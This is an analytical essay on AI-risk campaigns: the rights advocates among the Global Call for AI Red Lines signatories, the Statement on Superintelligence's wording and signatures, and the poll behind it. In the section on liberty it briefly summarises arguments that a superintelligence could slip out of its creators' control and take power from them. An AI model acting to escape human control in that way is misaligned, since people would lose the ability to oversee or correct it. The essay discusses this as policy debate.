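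Rights advocates have asked for more than this kind of restriction. *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, published by the digital rights organisation Access Now, introduces a joint statement by Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other groups and individuals. It does not mention Anthropic's contract. The signatories want AI kept out of the entire military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and want companies to stop supplying systems for it. Access Now adds that armed forces have already used AI tools for mass surveillance and to speed up lethal force in Gaza and Iran. Daniel Leufer, who leads its policy work on emerging technologies, said that AI companies cannot claim to benefit all of humanity while profiting from military contracts, and called for an end to "hollow ethical posturing". A contract that ruled out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous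 weapons would not meet this demand if it let an AI system draw up the list of targets for a human officer to approve.

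## Rights advocates among the Global Call's signatories

When the Global Call for AI Red Lines launched in September 2025, its organisers told the press that concern about AI had spread "beyond the AI scientific community" to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. According to the call's website, its signatories grew from more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations at launch to more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations by July 2026. The organisers publish the signatories' names, so readers can roughly check the claim about human rights.

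### The organisations by main work

The website's list of organisations had 101 entries in July 2026. The Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication appeared twice, so there were 100 organisations, and each count below is also a percentage.

The simplest rule is to sort the signatory organisations by their main work. A rights organisation mainly defends rights. An AI safety organisation mainly works on dangerous AI failures or other catastrophic risks, through research, training, funding or campaigning. A business sells products or services, or represents firms that do. All other organisations, including think tanks and general research institutes, count as "other".

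| Group | Number | Examples | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 5 | Paradigm Initiative, Manushya Foundation, LAPIN, Center for Digital Democracy, International Network Against Cyber Hate | Eleven organisations now under "other" |
| AI safety | 28 | Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, PauseAI | Conjecture, Safe AI Fund and Seldon Lab, which are close to businesses |
| Business | 16 | Z.ai, Spotlab.ai, TIC Council | Make.org, which runs public consultations |
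| Other | 51 | Demos, Globethics, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Effective Altruism Sweden and the Centre for Future Generations, which are close to AI safety |

The eleven doubtful rights cases matter most here:

- Three work on journalism and media: the Bangladesh network, the Center for Media Research in Nepal and Colombia's Fundación Gabo.
- Two protect children: ChildSafeNet and the Safe AI for Children Alliance.
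- Three want citizens to have more say: Gambia Participates, Democracy Without Borders and Connected by Data.
- The other three are a Nigerian technology and development centre (CITAD), an American group for equity in education (CLEAR) and Peace Movement Aotearoa in New Zealand.

All of them touch on rights, and somebody else could reasonably include them. That would raise the rights share from 5% to 16%, still well below the 28% for AI safety.

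The first 63 names on the list are in nearly alphabetical order and the remaining 37 are not, so the later names are probably organisations that mostly joined after the launch. The alphabetical part includes 24 AI safety groups and only two rights groups, Paradigm Initiative and LAPIN. The other 37 names include four AI safety groups and three rights groups. If the order does reflect when organisations joined, the coalition became broader after the launch, but it gained more businesses (ten) than rights organisations.

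The list also omits some supporters. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that defends press freedom, announced that its executive director, Edetaen Ojo, had signed personally and on its behalf, but the organisation is not among the 100. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign partner that commented on the draft, is also missing. The organisers seem to have kept partners off this list, and some of the 20 partner organisations at the launch may have been rights groups. Five is therefore a minimum, though a few additions would make little difference.

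### The rights advocates who signed

Paradigm Initiative, based in Lagos, campaigns for digital rights and internet access across Africa. Manushya Foundation began in Thailand and supports human rights defenders and affected communities in Southeast Asia. LAPIN, the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet in Brasília, studies data protection and the Brazilian state's use of face recognition. The Center for Digital Democracy in Washington has long campaigned against companies that track and profile people online, particularly children. The International Network Against Cyber Hate, based in Amsterdam, brings together groups that monitor and report online hate.

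Three of these five are outside Europe and North America. Including the doubtful cases, ten of 16 are. The AI safety groups are far more concentrated in those two regions, with a few exceptions such as AI Safety Vietnam and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The rights groups therefore widen the campaign's geographic reach as well as its subject matter, which is useful because the campaign needs the votes of governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

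The campaign's homepage also shows 65 individuals, three of them organisers. By the same rule, six are rights advocates:

- Mary Robinson is a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.
- Maria Ressa, who announced the Call, co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.
- Thibaut Bruttin is director general of Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which defends press freedom. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, in a speaker's biography (IGF (2025)), credits him with helping to evacuate Afghan journalists and set up press freedom centres in Ukraine.
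- Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy presses governments to protect rights in their AI laws.
- Beeban Kidron, a member of the British House of Lords, founded the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.
- 'Gbenga Sesan runs Paradigm Initiative.

Kate Crawford is a borderline case. She is a professor at the University of Southern California and a researcher at Microsoft, and has written critically about the labour, data and political power behind AI. Her work is important to rights advocates, but she is primarily a scholar. Including her would bring the number of rights advocates to seven of 65, or about a tenth.

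Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page lists several hundred more names. Joe Cannataci, a former UN special rapporteur on privacy, probably has the most direct experience of any signatory with mass surveillance as a human rights problem. The list also includes Merve Hickok, president of Rotenberg's centre; Courtney Radsch, director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty; Donny Utoyo, founder of ICT Watch in Indonesia; Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub in Kenya; and a Brazilian public defender working in East Timor.

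More of the rights advocates who signed work on press freedom than on privacy. Ressa, Bruttin, Ojo and Radsch all work on journalism, while Cannataci and Rotenberg are the main privacy specialists. The signed text mentions disinformation but not surveillance, so people who defend journalism have an obvious reason to sign that is unrelated to surveillance.

### The large rights groups that are missing

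In July 2026, the Call's list of signatory organisations did not include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, EDRi, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), ARTICLE 19, AlgorithmWatch or Privacy International. These are among the best-known groups working on surveillance, and several have spent years fighting face recognition. The list included rights groups in Lagos and Brasília, but not the large ones in London, Brussels, Berlin and New York.

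The homepage shows only 65 people out of more than 300, so it is a poor guide to whether their staff signed as individuals. The lists of individuals and organisations can also differ. Bruttin is on the homepage as head of RSF, but RSF is not among the organisations.

An organization's absence from the list of signatories also does not mean that it refused to sign. ARTICLE 19 and Amnesty International had both used the phrase "red lines" in their own work on bans before the launch, so neither objected to the idea itself. AlgorithmWatch is a harder case because it has argued that warnings about distant dangers distract from present harms. None of the other eight has publicly turned the Call down.

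The Global Call's timetable may explain part of this. In their acknowledgements, the organisers thank Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Anoush Tatevossian for contacting policymakers and civil society, but The Future Society became a partner only in July 2025, about two months before the launch. A large human rights organisation usually needs its lawyers, policy staff and regional offices to approve a joint text, and two months over the summer is not long for that.

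But the list stayed open afterwards. Anyone of "significant standing or achievement" could apply through the website, and the reviewers seem to have been generous, since the longer list includes teachers, students and an excavator operator. The nine groups had another ten months to join and, going by the list, didn't, so a missed invitation doesn't explain their absence very well. They may have disagreed with the text, had their own campaigns to run, or thought another signature wasn't worth the trouble, but the list doesn't show which.

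### Who was new to appeals about catastrophe

Saying that the Call "drew in" rights advocates implies that they had previously stayed away from appeals about catastrophic AI risk. An advocate who had already signed one was willing to join such campaigns before anyone mentioned surveillance or social scoring.

| Signatory | Earlier appeal on catastrophic risk | New to such appeals? |
|---|---|---|
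| Mary Robinson | The Elders' letter, February 2024; Venice statement on AI safety, 2024 | No |
| Marc Rotenberg | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | No |
| Maria Ressa | None known | Apparently |
| Thibaut Bruttin | None known | Apparently |
| Beeban Kidron | None known | Apparently |
| 'Gbenga Sesan | None known | Apparently |
| Kate Crawford (borderline) | None known | Apparently |

Four of the six rights advocates on the homepage therefore look like newcomers. However, "none known" does not rule out an earlier signature. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* alone has 31,810 signatures, and one of the four may have signed a less prominent appeal.

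Robinson's earlier signature is the more revealing of the two. It was on an open letter that The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published with the Future of Life Institute in February 2024, while she chaired the group. The signatories warn of climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI (The Elders, 2024). They ask world leaders to pay for the move to clean energy, restart arms control talks, agree a fair pandemic treaty and begin building global governance for AI, to make it "a force for good, not a runaway risk". They admit that nobody yet knows how significant AI's risks will be.

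The letter is about threats to humanity's existence and does not mention surveillance, social scoring or biased algorithms. It mentions dignity and rights once, in a list of principles for good leaders. Still, well-known defenders of human rights signed it, including Robinson; Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, another former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Hina Jilani, a human rights advocate from Pakistan; Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and Nobel laureate; and Denis Mukwege, the Congolese gynaecologist who won the same prize. Of these five, only Robinson is among the 65 people on the Global Call's homepage.

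The Elders' letter counts against the idea that rights advocates will only sign an appeal if it includes rights harms. However, Robinson, Zeid and Jilani were members of The Elders, so they were in effect signing their own organisation's letter. AI was also only one of the four threats it covered, so Ebadi or Mukwege may have signed because of the nuclear or pandemic threat. The letter shows that some rights advocates were willing to sign warnings of catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence that they were worried about AI in particular.

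Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia and Nobel peace laureate, also signed both the Elders letter and the Global Call, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark. By July 2026 the Call's website listed Santos as chair of The Elders. The Future of Life Institute counts 2,672 signatures on the Elders letter, and the Call's organisers could approach the most prominent signatories knowing that they had already signed a similar appeal.

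Rotenberg had gone further than Robinson, because the pause letter was entirely about AI. When he signed it in 2023, he called it timely and important, and his centre announced a complaint about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The letter contains no ban on surveillance either, but it warns of propaganda flooding "our information channels" and asks for watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic. Rotenberg, a lawyer who had been asking regulators to restrain AI companies, could support a pause without sharing the Future of Life Institute's view of superintelligence.

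An earlier appeal had already combined the two kinds of harm. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asked for three American policies to address both "current and future harms of AI". Encode, as the group is now called, is one of the Global Call's 100 organisations, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, appears on the Call's homepage.

### What rights advocates gave as reasons

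Few rights advocates have said that the rights harms mattered, though such statements would be the best evidence that they did. The website quotes eight signatories. Only Ressa mentions human rights, and none mentions surveillance or impersonation. The other seven write about irreversible damage, machines more intelligent than people, or the need for governments to act together.

Even Ressa's statement is difficult to interpret. She lists systematic human rights violations among the dangers, then argues that when countries face "irreversible, borderless threats", cooperation is the only rational way to pursue their national interests. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines made the same argument about "global, irreversible threats that know no borders" in the launch version of their FAQ. Arthur Grimonpont, who wrote the first draft of the FAQ, also approached Ressa about the announcement.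 The similarity suggests that the organisers helped with her quotation, as campaigns often do. She presumably agreed with it, but it is not a very independent account of why she signed.

Shortly before the Call, Bruttin asked for "concrete measures for stronger regulation" in a statement on the declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The statement appears in the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. RSF was pleased that the declaration covered threats to reliable information, which the previous year's Seoul declaration had left out, but complained that it contained no practical steps to regulate the industry. A call for binding international limits with a deadline fits those complaints equally well with or without an example about surveillance.

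Media Rights Agenda issued a press release about joining the Call, but it says little about the group's own reasons. The release is mostly a summary of the Call's text and a list of eminent co-signatories, including Robinson, Ressa, Sesan and several Nobel laureates. It repeats the phrase about systematic human rights violations alongside the other dangers, without special emphasis. The prominence of the names suggests that the other signatories were part of the reason it joined.

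The announcement of Rotenberg's talk, which mentions bans on mass surveillance and social scoring, is still the clearest link between the Call and the rights harms. It gives the reason needed to support the claim that these harms drew rights advocates to the Call, but Rotenberg had already signed the pause letter two years earlier.

Two supporters who are not on the organisation list were more explicit about surveillance than most signatories. The Human Rights Research Center's *Global Leaders Sound Alarm* (2025), published four days after the launch, said that the signatories feared governments or corporations would use AI for surveillance, manipulation or lethal force, and demanded immediate safeguards. The centre must have taken surveillance from the FAQ examples or from press reports of them. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps civil society groups use AI, also mentioned social scoring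 and mass surveillance when he described the campaign to CIVICUS. But he said civil society should take part for another reason, to get excluded voices represented in the policy debate.

These two cases are the best evidence that the examples had some effect. A rights group could recognise its own concerns in them and then recommend the Call to others. But neither organisation was on the list of signatories ten months later.

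### Invitations, the UN and Ressa's part

Personal contact explains much of who signed. In their acknowledgements, the organisers thank two people for identifying key signatories and one, Delfina Belli, for collecting "key Italian signatories". Six of the 65 people on the homepage are Italian: a former prime minister, a Nobel laureate in physics, a vice president of the Chamber of Deputies, a former education minister, a climate scientist and a member of the European Parliament. None of the dangers in the text particularly concerns Italy, so the most likely explanation for their number is that someone who knew whom to ask asked them.

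Something similar may have happened with the press freedom advocates. In 2023 RSF brought together a commission of 32 people from 20 countries to write the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a set of ethical principles for news organisations. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2023), Ressa chaired the commission, and its members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University. Grimonpont, then at RSF, was its rapporteur. Ressa, Russell, Marcus and Schiffrin later signed the Call, as did RSF's new director general.

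They had also been using similar arguments. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) about the commission cites the ban on human cloning and the nuclear non-proliferation treaties as examples of societies restraining a technology for ethical reasons. The Call's organisers used the same two precedents 20 months later. So Ressa and RSF may have been new to appeals about catastrophe, but they already knew several of the people behind this one and probably found its reasoning familiar. Acquaintance was not enough by itself, though, since Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation and Wairagala Wakabi, who runs an internet policy organisation in East and Southern Africa, also sat on the commission, and neither is on the Call's homepage.

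Ressa's speech announcing the Call could not have persuaded the first 200 people on the list, because they had already signed. The organisers may have mentioned her when they invited others, though there is no record of this in the acknowledgements. Her speech more plausibly influenced people and groups who joined later, such as Manushya Foundation, which works in the region where she is best known and appears in the later part of the list.

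The UN setting probably helped as well. Human rights organisations are used to lobbying at the UN, and an appeal to governments at the General Assembly looks more like their usual work than an open letter to AI laboratories. Robinson and Cannataci had held UN human rights posts, and Sesan sits on the leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. But every signatory saw the same setting and the same list of dangers, so the names alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

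The text's vagueness may matter more than either. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 is a useful comparison because it mentions no rights harms. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that it attracted many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter two months earlier, among them OpenAI's chief executive, who had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance. The new statement was only 22 words long and did not call for a moratorium, and these changes brought in new people without any change to the kinds of harm. The Global Call is also short and unspecific, and Segerie's reason for leaving out the word "extinction" implies that omitting a harm did much to attract signatories.

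Rights advocates may also have helped shape the Call. The organisers single out Rotenberg, along with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and SaferAI, for comments on the draft. He specialises in the kind of prohibition listed under "uses" in the FAQ, and his former organisation founded the coalition behind the Universal Guidelines for AI. The acknowledgements do not say what he suggested. But if he helped to put rights into the Call, his signature is hardly evidence that the rights harms attracted him. The names of people who declined to sign, with their reasons, would be more informative than additional signatures, but campaigns almost never publish them.

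## The Statement on Superintelligence: civil liberties in the preamble, a ban in the demand

The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call. AFP reported the same day, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon.

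News reports from 22 October 2025 and the institute's newsletter that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, confirm the October date, but two of the institute's pages give other dates. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, although it announces a launch "today". The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, the day the Global Call came out.

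### The preamble, phrase by phrase

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a paragraph of context and a demand. The context says that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity, but warns that many leading companies also intend to build superintelligence within a decade. The *Statement* defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release requires this only for "most" of them. A system that surpassed everyone in mathematics, law and programming but was very bad at negotiating would probably meet only the press release's definition.

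The next sentence contains the mixed harm list. According to the institute, the companies' goal has raised concerns that range from the economic to the existential:

- **"Human economic obsolescence and disempowerment".** If machines do every job better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages. They also lose the power to strike or resign, which is where disempowerment comes in.
- **"Losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control".** Civil liberties are the freedoms that law protects against the state, such as speech, assembly, privacy and a fair trial. Freedom and dignity are broader and vaguer. "Control" could mean people's control over their own lives or humanity's control over its machines. The press release has "human control", which suggests the second.
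- **"National security risks".** The institute does not specify whose security, or whether the danger comes from a rival state, a terrorist group or the AI system itself.
- **"Even potential human extinction".** The word "even" marks this as the far end of the scale.

The order of the preamble presents the loss of liberty as a step toward something worse. Rights advocates might find this a little odd, because they usually treat a loss of liberty as serious enough by itself.

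In this sentence, the danger to civil liberties comes from the attempt to build superintelligence, not from cameras and benefits algorithms already in use. The institute also doesn't say who holds the concerns, so a signatory could doubt half of them. Some press coverage removed that ambiguity. Nolan's (2025) Fortune report, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, attributed the warnings about displacement, national security and civil liberties to the signatories themselves.

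Someone at the institute chose to include the language about rights. The preamble's last sentence, about creating "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who share a view, closely follows the introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. That introduction refers only to "advanced AI's most severe risks" and does not mention freedom or dignity.

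### The demand, and a surveillance system outside it

The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should end only once scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in".

None of the harms in the preamble appears in the demand. The Global Call gave governments until the end of 2026, but the Statement sets no deadline and addresses nobody in particular. It does not propose a way to enforce the ban, or say who would decide that scientists agree or which country's public has to buy in.

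Suppose an interior ministry connects its railway station cameras to face-recognition software, buys location data from phone apps, and uses a language model to read residents' social media posts and write a weekly note on everyone who has attended a protest. Companies can supply all of this with existing AI. The ministry would be ignoring UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against mass surveillance and the surveillance example in the Global Call's FAQ. However, neither the ministry nor its suppliers would violate the Statement's ban, because it covers only superintelligence.

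The ministry's system might count as the kind of AI that the campaign prefers. In the press release, the institute contrasts superintelligence with "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education, and the ministry bought its software because it is highly controllable. The distinction between tools and superintelligence helps identify machines that might escape their owners' control, but not controllable systems that their owners use to do harm.

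Supporters of the Statement accept that its scope is narrow. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who signed it, took it to cover only actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On his reading, companies could still build ordinary AI systems and use them for many purposes. He added that the Statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

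Meeting the two conditions would not protect liberty either. A government might develop a superintelligence that scientists agree is safe and obedient, win a referendum on it by a large majority, and use it to watch an unpopular minority. The signatories did not define "safely", which could be read to exclude any system that people can abuse. Yoshua Bengio takes roughly this view in the press release, where he says systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or malicious use. But a ministry that watches protesters under a law passed by parliament would deny that its use is malicious.

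### How superintelligence might threaten liberty

There is a serious case that superintelligence would endanger civil liberties, although the Statement does not spell it out. Repressive governments have always needed many helpers, such as informers, clerks, censors and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate, leak documents or desert. A government with a superintelligence could replace most of them. It would also depend less on the public's work and taxes, which have historically given people some leverage over their rulers. Laws that guarantee free speech might remain with nobody strong enough to enforce them.

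This could happen gradually and without a coup. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) publicised a podcast interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, about how humans could lose power without an AI takeover.

Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's executive director, doubts that any government would stay in charge of a superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) summarises his study *Control Inversion*, in which he argues that on the current path a superintelligence would absorb power from its creators and would not be under meaningful human control. That would be a different kind of rights catastrophe, because rights are claims against somebody a court can order to stop, and a court could not usefully give orders to a system that nobody controls.

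The two scenarios conflict, because if Aguirre is right, no dictator could rely on a superintelligence for long. But people would lose their liberty in both cases, and a government that wrongly expected to win might suspend many freedoms during the race. If either argument is sound, a ban on superintelligence protects rights, and a rights advocate could sensibly sign the statement for that reason without expecting the ban to remove any surveillance cameras.

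On a weaker reading, the institute included the rights words mainly to make more people feel that the Statement was for them. Deleting "freedom, civil liberties, dignity" would not change what the signatories ask for. A sample post in the campaign's materials for supporters, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, asks for a ban on reckless development until superintelligence "can be made safe and controllable" and does not mention liberty. The demands that Anthony Aguirre (2026) addressed to governments in *Statement*, after the UN General Assembly opened that September, do not mention rights either. He wanted governments to license AI systems, hold companies liable and their executives criminally liable, halt recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from markets.

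The institute addresses surveillance in its other work. Its November 2025 newsletter opposed a plan to override American states' AI laws, partly because states would lose the ability to deal with surveillance and discrimination. In February 2026, when the Department of War was pressing Anthropic to drop the limits in its contract, institute president Max Tegmark said that "our safety and basic rights" should not depend on a company's internal policy and asked lawmakers to turn the red lines into law. The following month, the institute joined *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which reuses the ban and adds demands about rights. The concern looks genuine enough, but in the October 2025 statement the institute used it as a reason for the ban and left any restriction on surveillance to other campaigns.

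### The names in the press release

The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The press release names 25 of them, leaving out the institute's own leaders. Sorted by what they are best known for, they come from these fields:

| Background | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scholarship | 7 | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Daron Acemoğlu, Yuval Noah Harari |
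| National security and the military | 4 | Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Jon Wolfsthal, Mark Beall |
| Religion | 3 | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti |
| Arts and entertainment | 3 | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |
| Business | 2 | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson |
| Conservative media | 2 | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Royalty | 2 | Prince Harry and Meghan, Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
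| Human rights and disarmament | 2 | Mary Robinson, Beatrice Fihn |

Robinson is the only clear rights advocate. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Her work is based on humanitarian law, but it concerns weapons of mass destruction, so she is closer to the tradition of campaigning against catastrophe. The Duke and Duchess of Sussex, whom the institute introduces as "digital safety advocates", might also count as rights advocates under a broad definition.

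Religious, royal, military and conservative figures account for 11 of the 25. Moore and Kim are American evangelical leaders. Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, would sign the same letter as Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Conservative outlets also covered the statement, including the website of the activist group Turning Point USA. The institute continued its outreach to believers in December 2025, inviting grant applications for religious projects about the race to build highly capable AI.

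The signatories featured in the press release were selected for publicity, so they show whom the organisers expected to impress the public. The organisers evidently thought that an admiral and a prince would help the campaign more than a privacy lawyer would, though some of the tens of thousands of other signatories surely defend rights for a living. Tristan Harris, a signatory known for his criticism of social media companies, described the coalition similarly. He listed national security leaders, AI scientists, "bipartisan political voices" and technology founders, and did not mention human rights.

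Robinson was not a new recruit either, so the words "civil liberties" cannot explain her willingness to join appeals about catastrophe.

### Three reasons for signing

Robinson's comment is the best evidence in the press release of what a rights advocate saw in the Statement. She said that AI could help "advance human rights, tackle inequality, and protect our planet", but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She wanted human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice. She did not name a right that superintelligence would violate or mention surveillance.

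Russell defended the proposal on grounds of catastrophic risk. He pointed out that the developers themselves say the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and asked whether adequate safety measures were too much to expect. He also said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

That is hard to reconcile with a text that calls for a "prohibition". Another signatory, Mary-Anne Williams of the University of New South Wales, described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell has a point, since governments also forbid the sale of a new medicine until its maker shows that it is safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. But the second condition, strong public buy-in, goes beyond a safety requirement. Drug companies do not need it for each new pill, and it would let the public refuse a superintelligence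 that every scientist considered safe.

The actor Gordon-Levitt complained about existing AI products. He asked whether AI needs to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make enormous sums from advertising, and said that this is what large technology companies mean by superintelligence. Of the three, he came closest to the rights harms in the Global Call's examples, which include AI systems that pass as human and, since the revision, manipulative interactions with minors.

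The ban would not address his complaints. A company can run a chatbot that flirts with teenagers on a model far below superintelligence, and the ban would affect the company only if it tried to build something much more capable. He also included tools that "strengthen national security" among those that people want, and governments often justify surveillance systems in those terms. His reason for signing is therefore even further from the Statement's demand than Robinson's is. Both of them, and Russell too, could sign the Statement because it did not require them to agree on what was wrong with AI.

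### 71,390 or 134,015 signatures

The Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, although the institute's list of open letters had shown 134,015 a month earlier.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, launch | More than 700 | AFP |
| 22 October 2025, evening in Europe or afternoon in America | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Days after launch | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
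| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Just over a month after launch | More than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of letters |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of letters |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | The Statement's website |

The Future of Life Institute's list showed the same figure, 134,015, in February and June, so somebody had probably typed it in or the counter had stopped. The lower number may be the result of a clean-up that removed some 62,000 entries that failed the institute's checks. The institute says that it checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team review the names.

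The other possibility is that the Statement's website was out of date. The total must have passed 71,390 in November 2025, as it rose from 65,000 to 120,000, and a page that stopped updating then would still show that number the following July.

It is unclear whether signatures collected elsewhere explain the gap. People could also sign through Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on a discussion forum, plex (2025) guessed that this route involved fewer checks and fed into the same total. The 71,390 already includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō. The larger figure might have included many more, but the institute has not published a breakdown.

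"At least 71,390" is the safest figure to quote because it is true under both explanations. Even this minimum is more than twice the pause letter's total.

### The poll and Tegmark's 95%

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the Statement, presumably to show that superintelligence lacked the public buy-in the Statement demanded. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and then answered questions about benefits, risks and how fast development should go.

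The institute highlighted three results. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either held back until there is proof that people can control it safely, or never built. It also found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 12% opposed strong regulation. Only 5% wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible".

The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would. For expert-level AI, the institute reports the two groups separately: 40% want to wait for proof of safety and 17% want it never built. Its summary doesn't give this split for superhuman AI. Nolan's report in Fortune mentioned only the "until" group, which made the public sound more open to superintelligence than it may be. People in the "never" group support the prohibition but not the conditions for lifting it.

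In the press release, Tegmark turned the third result into a slogan. "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he said, "and experts want to ban it." He evidently subtracted 5% from 100%. That works only if everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible" opposes a race, and the poll's other figures suggest otherwise:

- Taking away the 64% who wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, and the 5% who wanted it quickly, leaves 31%. These people may have preferred some other pace or had no opinion.
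- Since 12% opposed strong regulation and only 5% wanted maximum speed, at least 7% opposed strong regulation without asking for maximum speed. Tegmark's 95% includes them.
- Someone can dislike racing and still want their own country to finish first if others race anyway. The "as quickly as possible" option does not capture that view.

The slogan can be defended if taken very literally, because people who are unsure about a race don't actively want one. But most readers will take it to mean that 95% are against a race, which the poll doesn't support. The institute's summary is also wrong to call "as quickly as possible" the "status quo", because someone could be content with the present pace and rules without wanting maximum speed.

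A later poll by the same organisation points to a lower figure. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters, asked in February 2026 to choose between opposing statements, rejected "fast-and-loose development". Even this figure is probably too high, because hardly anyone would choose an option described that way. It is still a large majority, so Tegmark had a strong result without exaggerating.

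In the October poll, the most popular reasons for opposing advanced AI concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and concentration of power. The institute also cites a YouGov survey from March 2025 in which 74% of American adults worried about AI concentrating power in technology companies, while 37% worried that it could end the human race. An organisation seeking the widest possible support would therefore have good reason to mention power and freedom in the preamble as well as extinction. That fits the weaker reading of the rights language, but it also means that many people share the concern.

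### Civil liberties in the reception

Journalists emphasized different harms. Greg Otto, editor-in-chief of the security news site CyberScoop, wrote that concerns about national security, civil liberties and disempowerment were "front and center". The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* opened with the risk of extinction. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* listed threats to civil liberties among several risks and noted that the pause letter had not slowed the industry at all.

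One prominent objection was about unchecked power. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. As Mowshowitz reports his argument, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless the whole world coordinates to stop it, and that coordination would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which Ball thought would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

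People who care about civil liberties should take this objection seriously, because a ban meant partly to protect freedom could in principle be enforced by mass surveillance. An agency that had to prevent anyone on Earth from building a certain kind of software might want to inspect data centres, read engineers' messages and, as computers improve, search much smaller machines. The signatories do not propose any of this, but they do not rule it out.

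Several people replied to Ball. A commenter named Simeon argued that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. The blogger Scott Alexander defended making statements of intent before there is a plan, arguing that nobody will work on the details until people know that others share their concern. He also asked why Ball's imagined agency would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the Statement to early demands to ban child labour, whose supporters did not first define "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to implement.

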